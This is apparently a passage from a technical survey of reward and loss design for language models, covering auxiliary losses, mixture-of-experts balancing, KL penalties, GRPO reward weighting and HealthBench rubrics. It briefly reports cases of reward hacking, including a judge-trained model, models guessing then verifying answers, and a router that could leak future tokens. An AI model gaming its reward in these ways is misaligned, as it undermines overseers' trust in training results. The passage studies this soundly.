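*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) gives the most exact statement of the shaping theorem in this group but does not use it. The paper trains a controller for a *harness*, the software around a language model that decides when the model should look something up, call a tool, check a draft or submit its work. Yi and Song prove a version of the theorem for tasks with a limited number of steps, then set the potential to zero everywhere and reward only the quality of the final result.

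Their reason is that a bonus for a good habit, such as checking, can change the best policy. Suppose submitting a draft at once earns an average reward of 0.80, and an unnecessary check uses time and lowers this to 0.78. With a bonus of 0.05 for checking, the controller would earn 0.83 by making the unnecessary check, which is more than it would earn by submitting at once.

Yi and Song measured checking and revising separately, without rewarding either. The quality of the final result was higher than with baseline harnesses by 18.2 percentage points on an adapted customer-service test, 13.2 on a database test and 10.0 on coding. The same scoring procedure produced both the training reward and these results, so they show that the controller learned what was rewarded, but not whether the reward reflected the real task.

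### When the reasoning is part of the task

In Lean, a proof passes only if every step holds, so rewarding the outcome also rewards sound reasoning. But on an ordinary maths problem, a model can reach the right number by a wrong or irrelevant method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that guess the answer to a science question and then verify it, without deriving it. The paper conjectures that training on final answers encourages this, because a guess that might be right always has a better expected reward than giving up. It suggests penalizing bad methods as well as wrong results, but no controlled training experiment has tested the conjecture yet.

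An engineer may need only a verified guess, but a student who wants to learn the method, or a scientist who plans to build on the derivation, also needs sound steps. For the student and the scientist, the step score measures part of the task, and exact potential-based shaping would cancel it, as it cancelled the parcel robot's reward for gentle handling.

The designer should then give the steps a lasting weight. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) does this for school maths problems by combining the outcome reward with the share of steps that match a reference solution. A share can't exceed 1, so the model can't raise it indefinitely by adding steps. According to the paper, this reward should encourage readable reasoning that follows the reference, but a sound solution that uses another method could earn less reward.

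If the steps count as part of the task, the finished model also needs a different test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a scorer that rewards plausible steps may teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy test on MATH exposed the empty steps because the model's answers got worse. Someone would have to read the solutions to find bad reasoning that ended in the right number, since the accuracy test would miss it.

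## Auxiliary losses in language-model training

The step scores in the last section were rewards for text that a model had written. Engineers can also put a helping signal into the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to make as small as possible. When a language model learns from ordinary text, its main loss is high if it gave the actual next word a low probability. An *auxiliary loss* is an extra term, added for another purpose:

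total loss = main loss + α × auxiliary loss

An auxiliary loss acts directly on the model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas a shaping reward changes how much reward an agent receives for its actions. The main task usually depends on the same parameters as the auxiliary loss.

### Two gradients, one set of parameters

The *gradient* of a loss states how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and each training step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of the task loss is (1, 0) and the auxiliary gradient is (−0.5, 1). The combined gradient is (1 − 0.5α, α). A small step of size η then changes the task loss by about

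−η × (1 − 0.5α)

The step therefore reduces the task loss only if α is below 2. At α = 1 the task loss falls half as fast as it would without the auxiliary loss, and at α = 3 it rises. The auxiliary loss falls only if α is above 0.4, so both losses fall when α is between 0.4 and 2. The step also moves the second parameter, which has no immediate effect on the task. That change may help later, which is the usual reason for adding an auxiliary loss, but the gradients at one step aren't enough to tell whether it will.

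The weight also affects where training ends. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one parameter, θ. The main loss, (θ − 10)², is lowest at 10, and the auxiliary loss, θ², is lowest at 0. If the auxiliary loss has weight α, the combined loss is lowest at 10/(1 + α). With α = 1, training stops at 5, where the two gradients cancel, and with α = 0.1 it stops at about 9.1. Potential-based shaping avoids this shift because its rewards cancel out, but auxiliary gradients don't cancel in this way, and no similar theorem guarantees that an auxiliary loss leaves the best solution unchanged.

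### Keeping the experts busy

Many of the largest language models use a design called *mixture of experts*. Some of their layers contain many small sub-networks, the experts, and a *router* that scores every expert for each token. The router sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The model can then have far more parameters without doing more computation per token.

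Without some correction, the router tends to favour a few experts. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) describes a cycle in which the favoured experts get more training, become better and are sent more tokens, while the others hardly learn. The imbalance also wastes money because the processors that hold the other experts sit idle.

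The usual remedy is a balancing loss. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, write it for N experts as

balancing loss = α × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here fᵢ is the number of tokens sent to expert i, divided by an even share, and Pᵢ is the average score the router gives that expert. Suppose a router sends each of 100 tokens to one of four experts. If every expert gets 25 tokens and an average score of 0.25, each f is 1 and the sum of fᵢPᵢ is 1. If one expert gets 70 tokens and the others get ten each, f is 2.8 for the popular expert and 0.4 for the rest. With average scores of 0.7 for the popular expert and 0.1 for the rest, the sum is 2.08. Token counts have no useful gradient, so training lowers the loss by changing the scores. It pushes down the popular expert's score seven times as hard as each of the others', since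 2.8 is seven times 0.4.

The balancing loss does not depend on which expert suits a token. If 70 of the tokens are computer code and one expert is good at code, the loss still favours sending some of the code to other experts. It also affects earlier layers, because the router's scores depend on what those layers compute. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) asks whether part of layer 1 should be responsible for load balancing in layer 10.

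Wang and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0 for the auxiliary loss. The router relied on a few experts when the weight was small, while a large weight kept the load balanced but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

### A bias in place of the loss

Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University then removed the balancing loss. They gave each expert a *bias*, a number the router adds to the expert's score when choosing where to send a token. The bias starts at 0, and after each batch of text a fixed rule lowers it by 0.001 for every expert with more than the average load and raises it by 0.001 for every expert with less.

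Suppose a token scores 0.62 for expert A and 0.60 for expert B. If A stays overloaded and B underloaded, the biases narrow the gap by 0.002 per batch, and after 11 batches the token goes to B. The layer still weights B's output by the original 0.60. Because a separate rule sets the biases, balancing adds no gradient, and the model's parameters are trained on the language loss alone.

The team compared this method with a balancing loss with a weight of 0.001. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. A model that can only guess among ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10.

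| Model size | Balancing method | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Auxiliary loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion parameters | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion parameters | Auxiliary loss | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion parameters | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

The bias greatly improved the balance and lowered perplexity by about 0.6%. But better balance did not always bring better predictions. When the team changed each bias in proportion to the imbalance, the busiest expert's excess load fell from 4.4% to as little as 2.8%, but perplexity rose from 9.50 to 9.53.

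Perfect balance can even undermine the main task. In the Expert Choice method, each expert picks the same number of tokens, so later tokens can influence which experts process earlier ones. Wang and colleagues calculate that a nine-layer model with 16 experts could pass about 50 bits to each token this way, enough to identify the next token. Such a model could lower its training loss without learning to predict text.

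Han and Zhong explain why the bias rule works by describing routing as an assignment problem, in which the aim is to maximise the total score of the token-expert pairings while giving every expert the same number of tokens. The biases make tokens less likely to go to a crowded expert and more likely to go to an idle one. Solving the full problem for every layer and batch would take too long, so the rule takes one quick step towards the solution each time.

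They prove that, when scores are fixed and the bias changes are small enough, tokens move only towards less loaded experts, and every expert's load eventually comes within E − 1 tokens of an even share, where E is the number of experts. In their experiments, which use 64 experts and an even share of about 24,600 tokens, that bound would be 63 tokens. Real scores change throughout training, and for that case they prove a weaker guarantee for a version whose bias changes shrink over time.

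They also trained 216 models with a billion parameters each and compared the best settings for four balancing methods. The auxiliary loss gave the best balance but the worst language loss on held-out text, at 3.690. DeepSeek's bias rule reached 3.654, and the best variant, which makes gradually smaller changes, reached 3.646.

These figures come from unusual conditions. The training text, WikiText-103, has only about 100 million words, so training each model for 100,000 steps of 262,000 tokens repeated the text more than 200 times. The best weight for the auxiliary loss was 1, a hundred times the largest value Wang and colleagues had tried.

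### The case for keeping a balancing loss

According to Han and Zhong, DeepSeek used the bias rule to train its V3 and V4 models. But engineers who use the rule often keep some auxiliary losses. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) combines the bias with a balancing loss within each text sequence, weighted at 0.001, and cites DeepSeek for that loss. It also adds a loss, weighted at 0.0001, to keep the router's raw scores from growing too large.

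*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that DeepSeek found the bias insufficient on its own and got better results by adding a balancing loss with a low weight. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which the bias alone beat the loss alone. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) also found that the original rule did not balance the load well. Its modified rule corrects larger imbalances more strongly and limits the size of each bias.

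The clearest results in favour of the loss come from *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026), which averaged models' scores on seven tests, mostly of reading and general knowledge. At 746 million parameters, the model trained with the standard loss averaged 54.0%, compared with 50.8% for the better of two bias settings. At 10.3 billion, the model trained with the loss averaged 66.3%, compared with 64.3% for the one trained with the bias, and scored higher on all seven tests.

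The team used both methods as baselines for its own. The training recipe it adopted already included the auxiliary loss, which may have given that loss an advantage. At the larger size, the team reported results for only one speed of changing the biases, ten times the speed Wang and colleagues preferred. The team also used a different task metric from Wang and colleagues, who reported perplexity.

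Teng and colleagues' main objection to both methods is that equal traffic does not make the experts equally competent, so a token that goes to its second-best expert may be processed poorly. Their method keeps the balancing loss and gives more training weight to experts whose tokens have high losses. It raised the larger model's average to 67.7%.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, argue that the experts' work should be balanced over all the training text, whereas the usual loss balances it within each batch. Suppose a model has one expert for code and one for poetry, and one batch contains only code and the next only poetry. The experts do equal work over the two batches, but the usual loss penalises the model on both. Chen and colleagues replace the current load with a running average of past scores, so the loss encourages balance over all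 the text. They report better results than with either the usual loss or the bias.

Balancing use across experts may stop being helpful once a model has finished its general training. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) adapt models to narrower tasks such as mathematics. They use biases to let the less relevant experts go idle, while a few always-active experts collect information from the idle ones. This method beat existing fine-tuning methods by more than 2.5% on average.

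These comparisons mostly treat prediction or test scores as the task and balance as a means. A company that pays for the processors may also want low running costs, and may accept slightly worse predictions to get them. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* notes that researchers usually compare models on the language loss alone, and that judging the trade-off fairly would require further assumptions.

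### Following an auxiliary gradient only while it agrees

Du and colleagues proposed a general way to stop an auxiliary loss from harming the main task. At each step, they calculate the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The weighted version of their rule replaces the combined gradient with

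main gradient + auxiliary gradient × max(0, cosine)

The simpler version, used in most of their experiments, drops the auxiliary gradient when the cosine is negative and adds all of it otherwise. In the one-parameter example, training that starts at θ = −20 follows both gradients until θ = 0, because both losses fall along the way. Beyond 0 the gradients point in opposite directions, so training follows only the main one, to θ = 10.

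Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the rule converges to a local minimum of the main loss. The rule drops the auxiliary gradient whenever its cosine with the main gradient is negative, so the auxiliary gradient never makes such a step increase the main loss. The proof does not guarantee fast convergence, and in one of their small examples the rule slowed training. The rule can also drop a useful gradient. If the main gradient is (1, 0) and the auxiliary gradient is (−0.5, 1), their cosine is −0.45, so the rule drops the auxiliary gradient, although adding it with a weight of 1 would lower both losses.

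Du and colleagues tested the rule on image recognition, with one kind of object as the main task and another as the auxiliary task. When the two were similar, such as trimarans and catamarans, the rule improved performance on the main task early in training. When they were unrelated, adding the auxiliary loss at a constant weight hurt the main task throughout. The rule eventually brought accuracy back to the level of training on the main task alone, but it didn't start blocking the auxiliary gradient until around step 15,000. They suggest that noisy estimates of the cosine may explain the delay.

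Someone has to say which loss is the main one before the rule can be applied. If an engineer swapped the labels in the two-parameter example, training would follow (−0.5, 1) and drop (1, 0). Each step would then raise the original task loss by about 0.5η, and the guarantee would apply to the other loss.

People still have to choose the main task even when a network chooses the auxiliary one. Liu, Davison and Johns (2019), in *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning*, trained one network to invent finer categories for images, such as subdivisions of "dog", and another to learn them alongside the original categories. They trained the first network to invent categories that improved the second's accuracy on the original ones, which people had supplied. On the image collection CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 92.77% to as much as 93.49%. The first network tended to put every image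 in the same invented category, so the team gave it its own auxiliary loss to encourage variety.

### A charge for leaving the starting point

RLHF usually includes a term called the *KL penalty*, short for Kullback–Leibler. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on this reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

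Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability the trained model gives the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the original model gives it. If training has raised an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.02, the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3. The penalty is β times this logarithm, or about 0.3 when β = 0.1. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how much the trained model differs from the original.

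Engineers can write the penalty into the reward or into the loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes token-by-token versions in which the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies to every token.

Ziegler and colleagues gave the penalty several purposes. It keeps the model's answers varied and close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are valid. For some tasks, they also called it "an important part of the task definition". In those tasks, GPT-2 continued passages from books, and people chose the most cheerful or most vividly descriptive continuation. The people judged only the style, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

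The team chose a target KL divergence of 10 for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text, and adjusted β during training to keep the model near the target. After 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

### Why the penalty may belong to the objective

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the more general argument that the penalty helps define the goal. If a language model only maximises reward, the best policy is to produce the highest-scoring text every time. With the penalty, the best policy is

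π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In Bayesian terms, the original model supplies the starting beliefs and the reward supplies the evidence. The next table applies the formula to three possible answers:

| Answer | Original probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 57% | 34% | under 1% | 0% |
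| B | 30% | 1 | 32% | 47% | 29% | 0% |
| C | 10% | 1.2 | 11% | 19% | 71% | 100% |

The weight β on the penalty for departing from the original model affects which policy is best, not just how quickly training reaches it. Korbak and colleagues argue that even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, we would not want a model that could write only one text. They acknowledge that their theory gives little guidance on settings such as β, so an engineer still has to decide how much weight to give the original model.

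*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the penalty as "dense shaping across all tokens". The penalty does provide a signal at every token, but the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. This is because the token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole answer, which differs between answers and doesn't cancel.

The penalty may matter less in practice than either description suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using it often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The penalty can raise the reward model's score at a given distance without improving the quality the score is meant to measure.

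### Dropping the penalty for reasoning models

Several systems for training reasoning models leave out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *DAPO* (2025) rewards a model with 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far from its starting point. *UloRL* (2025) takes the same approach. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds that when a program can check the answers, the penalty isn't needed to keep the model within the limits of a learned reward model.

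That removes one of Ziegler and colleagues' reasons for using the penalty, but the penalty can also preserve what the model already knew. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without it for models that reason about images and text. The model trained without the penalty did better on reasoning at most stages of training but consistently worse on general tests. The paper attributes the worse general results to forgetting, as that model moved further from its starting point.

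*CARE-RFT* (2026) found a similar trade-off. The penalty preserved the model's factual accuracy and its *calibration* (how well its confidence matches its accuracy), but limited its gains on the MATH benchmark. The paper attributes the limited gains to the penalty having no upper limit. If the original model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it one in two, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 13. A penalty that large can outweigh the reward for a new way of reasoning that works.

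An engineer who judges the model only by its MATH score would drop the penalty, but one who also needs reliable facts would have reason to keep it or find a substitute. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses both the penalty and a separate auxiliary loss, meant to limit forgetting, that continues to train the model on example text during RLHF.

The original argument for the penalty should be strongest when the reward comes from a fallible judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this by training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on scores from another language model. The training runs used either no penalty or a penalty weight of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. Scores from a stronger judge, not used in this training, showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

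## Adding several rewards together: weights and their actual influence

A designer who writes a weight in front of a reward expects it to control how much that reward counts. But some training methods rescale the total after adding the rewards together, and this can undo the weights. GRPO, the method that compares a model's answers to the same prompt, works this way. It turns each answer's total reward r into an *advantage*:

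advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation, or spread, measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. The further an answer's advantage is above or below zero, the more training raises or lowers that answer's probability.

### Correctness at 10, format at 0.1

Suppose a designer gives 10 for a correct answer and 0.1 for good formatting, so that correctness counts a hundred times as much. The model writes eight answers to each of three prompts:

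| Group of eight answers | Rewards | Mean | Spread | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All well formatted, half correct | 10.1 or 0.1 | 5.1 | 5 | +1 or −1 |
| Two of each combination | 10.1, 10, 0.1 or 0 | 5.05 | about 5 | +1.01, +0.99, −0.99 or −1.01 |
| All wrong, half well formatted | 0.1 or 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | +1 or −1 |

When correctness and format both vary, good formatting raises the advantage by 0.02 and correctness raises it by about 2, as the designer intended. When every answer is wrong, good formatting raises it by 2, about as much as correctness did in the first case, and the format reward alone determines the update. Cutting its weight to 0.001 would make almost no difference, because the spread of rewards would shrink by the same factor.

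Such groups are common on hard problems. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, all eight answers are wrong 66% of the time.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give a formula for a reward's actual influence:

effective weight = written weight × spread of that reward / spread of the total

When every answer is wrong, correctness has no spread, so its effective weight is 0 and the effective weight of format is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 1. When both rewards vary, the effective weight of format is 0.1 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.01. *APEX* (2026) describes the same problem in training image generators, where the objectives with the most spread can dominate the update.

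*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* tested whether a smaller weight on the prediction reward would have prevented its agents' collapse. The agents earned a reward of 10 for completing a household task in a simulated world. With prediction-reward weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages in groups where every attempt failed stayed between about 7 and 9, and success ended at 0% or 1% every time. When the experimenter stopped dividing advantages by the spread of rewards within each group, success reached 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% without any prediction reward.

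### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, proposes a different repair. Its example has two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (The paper's version of the standard deviation gives 0.71 where the table above would have 1.) Totals of 0 and 2, or of 1 and 2, produce the same advantages. So when the other answer fails both requirements, an answer that meets both gets no more credit than an answer that meets only one.

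Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

A = w₁ × (r₁ − mean₁)/spread₁ + w₂ × (r₂ − mean₂)/spread₂ + …

It then normalises these sums across the whole batch of prompts. Before this step, totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and +1.41, while totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71.

In the format example, correctness now contributes 10 or −10 in groups split evenly between right and wrong answers, and format contributes 0.1 or −0.1. If half the groups in a batch are split this way and the rest are all wrong, the last step divides everything by about 7, so the all-wrong groups have advantages of only about 0.014 in either direction. But if every answer in the batch is wrong, the last step enlarges the format difference to full size again.

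The written weights still don't fully determine each reward's influence. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that GDPO in effect divides each weight by the standard deviation of that reward across the answers to a prompt. Suppose both weights are 1, and of 16 answers, eight are correct and 15 are well formatted. Being correct then raises an answer's score by 2, while being well formatted raises it by about 4.1.

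### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues first trained small models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. On a standard test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GDPO's advantage was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in formatting.

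GRPO without dividing by the spread, the change that had rescued the household agents, gave the tool-calling models 29.3% accuracy, but correct formatting fell to 0%. One likely reason is that the format reward had a much smaller range than the correctness reward and nothing enlarged it. The household agents lost nothing when their prediction reward had little influence on training, because it was only meant to help, whereas the tool-calling models needed the right format to do their job. Normalising each reward separately helped the tool-calling models, but two runs with the household agents ended at 31.2% and 42.2%, below the 49.5% reached without the prediction reward.

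On math problems, the team rewarded both correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. This table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition, followed by the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

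GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but every model was less accurate after training. On the other four mathematics tests, GDPO was more accurate in seven of the 12 comparisons, and GRPO was slightly more accurate in four.

For programming, Liu and colleagues rewarded passing tests and staying within the length limit. GDPO's pass rate was higher than GRPO's on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. When the team also rewarded code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about the same, but GDPO produced fewer buggy programs and fewer overlong responses.

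### When the easier reward wins

With both methods, the smallest model in the mathematics runs earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Liu and colleagues then kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight for the 7-billion-parameter model. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 barely changed how often it exceeded the length limit, and AIME responses became clearly longer only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model often optimizes the easier of two rewards regardless of the weights.

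To fix this, they gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% before training, and the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of responses were too long. Lowering the length weight also had a more predictable effect, with each reduction allowing more long responses.

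To see why the condition works better than a smaller weight, suppose that on a hard problem a model finds the answer 20% of the time if it reasons at length and 5% of the time if it is brief. The average rewards are:

| Reward | Reason at length | Answer briefly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for correct, 1 for brief | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| 1 for correct, 0.25 for brief | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 for correct, 1 more if also brief | 0.20 | 0.10 |

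A weighted sum favours the brief answer unless the length weight is below 0.15. If the success rates were 2% and 0.5%, the weight would have to be below 0.015, so a weight that works on one problem can fail on a harder one. With the condition, reasoning at length gets a higher reward on both problems at any length weight below 3.

In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much brevity makes up for a wrong answer. Rubric criteria can compensate for one another in the same way. Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct gives it no value in a wrong answer, which no choice of positive weights can do. This condition also removes the problem of groups in which every answer is wrong, since all of them earn 0 and there is no difference in reward to enlarge.

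The conditional reward can still favor brevity over accuracy. If the model solved an easier problem 95% of the time with long answers and 90% of the time with short ones, the reward would average 0.95 for long answers and 1.80 for short ones. Training would therefore favor short answers, even though they are five percentage points less accurate.

Rewarding only complete success can also speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies outputs that have to meet two constraints, one of which the model already meets far more often. The model can learn both faster when only outputs that meet both are rewarded, because rewarding partial success can leave it stuck on the easier constraint.

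But a condition removes the helping signal exactly when the model is failing, which is when that signal would be most useful. Girgis and colleagues found a problem of this kind when they trained a model to plan a car's path. Their benchmark's score drops to 0 if the car collides, leaves the drivable area or breaks certain other rules. When they used the score itself as the reward, the average score fell from 0.651 before reinforcement learning to 0.612 after it.

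A reward can also depend on a condition other than success at the main task. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, trains models to describe images and rewards good writing only if the caption's length is within a set range of a reference caption's. Without this condition, a model can lengthen its captions to mention more things or shorten them to avoid mistakes.

### Keeping the designer's weights

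Other remedies from 2026 differ in what they assume about the designer's priorities. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, assume that the written weights are right and change only the number GRPO divides by. Their divisor depends on how strongly the rewards rise and fall together, not on how large they are. In the format example, the all-wrong group would get advantages of ±0.05, compared with about 3.5 in a group where correctness also varies.

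A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a programming reward with seven parts solved 55 of 228 test problems, compared with 36 for GRPO and 37 for GDPO. However, 80.7% of its programs ran without errors, compared with 85.5% for GRPO, even though running without errors was one of the seven parts.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system at Alibaba that scales each reward by fixed reference statistics, so the scale stays the same across groups of answers. This assumes that a reward's spread in the reference data remains a fair unit for comparing it with other rewards throughout training. The system then feeds the combined reward into GRPO. If GRPO applies its usual division by the group's standard deviation, it could still enlarge a difference in a minor reward when the major rewards are equal.

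The same system also changes the weights during training. It gives more weight to areas where the model is weak and to safety risks, and less to signals that repeat what others already measure. Its designers chose to put risk first and not to count overlapping signals in full.

### Letting progress set the weights

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce a reward's weight as the model approaches the maximum:

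current weight = written weight × (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the average reward as a share of its possible range, and γ sets the strength of the effect. If the written weights are equal, γ is 1, and the model earns 95% of the format reward and 40% of the correctness reward, the current weights are 0.05 and 0.60.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to be correct and brief, and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests:

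| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| Weights based on variation (SAW) | 47.4% | 855 |
| Weights based on remaining room | 49.9% | 856 |

The method assumes that the reward with the most room for improvement should get the most weight. That suits a format reward the model has already learned to earn, but a safety reward at 99% would lose nearly all its weight even if the last 1% mattered most. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the method stops a reward from falling again after the model has learned to earn it. A reward may also be below its maximum because the model can't earn any more of it.

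*SAW* (2026) tends to give more weight to rewards that vary most relative to their average, assuming that variation shows where there is something to learn. Early in tool-calling training, this raised the weight on format, so the model learned the format sooner. A designer who considers format minor might have wanted a lower weight on it.

### Setting targets instead of weights

Girgis and colleagues ask the designer to set a target for each requirement, such as staying in the drivable area on 99% of trips. Training raises a requirement's weight while the car falls short of the target and lowers it once the car meets the target. This assumes the designer knows what target is high enough.

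Even so, the weights had little effect when the team added the rewards before normalising them. The drivable-area requirement received almost the maximum weight and still fell short of its target, while the reward for progress kept rising. On the benchmark's real driving scenes, the car complied with the requirement 88.7% of the time. When the team normalised each reward separately, compliance reached 92.8%, still below the target.

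On school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues made brevity the main reward and correctness a requirement with a target, reversing the usual labels. Their 7-billion-parameter model still answered 88.7% correctly, compared with 76.8% for GDPO, but its answers were about twice as long as GDPO's. The target was meant to stop the model from becoming brief at the expense of right answers. The researchers say they don't regard correctness as something to pursue only up to a threshold.

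Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Edit Next*, use targets only for the signals they consider secondary. Their model suggests further edits to people creating images in Alibaba's Qwen App. The main reward predicts which suggestions users will click, and only the weights on length and variety change during training. These weights rise, up to a fixed limit, when the model misses its length or variety target.

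None of the rewards directly checked whether an edit was possible, such as whether the object to be changed was in the picture. After training on clicks, the share of suggestions that didn't fit the image rose from 3.0% to 3.7%. Changing the weights could not have supplied the missing signal. The team added a sixth reward that checked suggestions against the image, and the share fell to 0.9%. (How much users' reactions should count also became an issue in an update to ChatGPT in April 2025.)

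### What a weight is supposed to mean

When two rewards rise and fall together, as when correct answers are usually well formatted, a weighted sum counts what they have in common twice. Olaleye and colleagues explain that this is a fault only under one reading of the weights. If a weight of 0.3 means that a point of format is worth 0.3 points of correctness, the sum needs no correction, but if it means that format should count 0.3 apart from what it shares with correctness, the sum does need one, and their method provides it.

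The correction can turn a small positive weight into a negative one. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens when the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment where the correlation was about 0.98, the corrected weights were 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format. The negative weight rewarded the model for bad formatting, and its average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

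## Turning expert priorities into rubric weights

The weights in the last section applied to every prompt in a training run. In medicine, priorities change from one question to the next, since one patient may need an ambulance and another advice about diet. A rubric can give each question its own criteria and weights, but someone has to decide which points matter most for each one.

### How physicians weighted HealthBench

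HealthBench tests how well language models handle medical conversations. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for each of 5,000 conversations and assigned points to every criterion, of which there are more than 48,000. A judge model then checks each answer against the criteria one at a time.

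Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The judge model's verdicts determine how many points an answer earns, and the score is that number divided by the sum of the positive points. Negative scores count as 0. In one of their examples, a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient with a bleeding joint whose blood pressure keeps falling:

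| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for emergency help in the first one or two sentences | +10 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 |

An answer that covers the fluids and the dose but never mentions emergency help scores (7 + 8 − 10)/25 = 0.2. One that only tells the clinician to call for help scores 10/25 = 0.4. Without the penalty, the first answer would score 0.6 and outscore the second. The call for help outweighs the other two items only because omitting it lowers the score by 20 points in total, more than those items can add.

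Completeness accounts for 39% of HealthBench's criteria, accuracy for 33%, and communication quality for only 8%. Physicians who answered without AI scored 0.13, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored 0.49 in the same comparison. One likely reason for the gap is that a doctor's short reply meets few of the completeness criteria.

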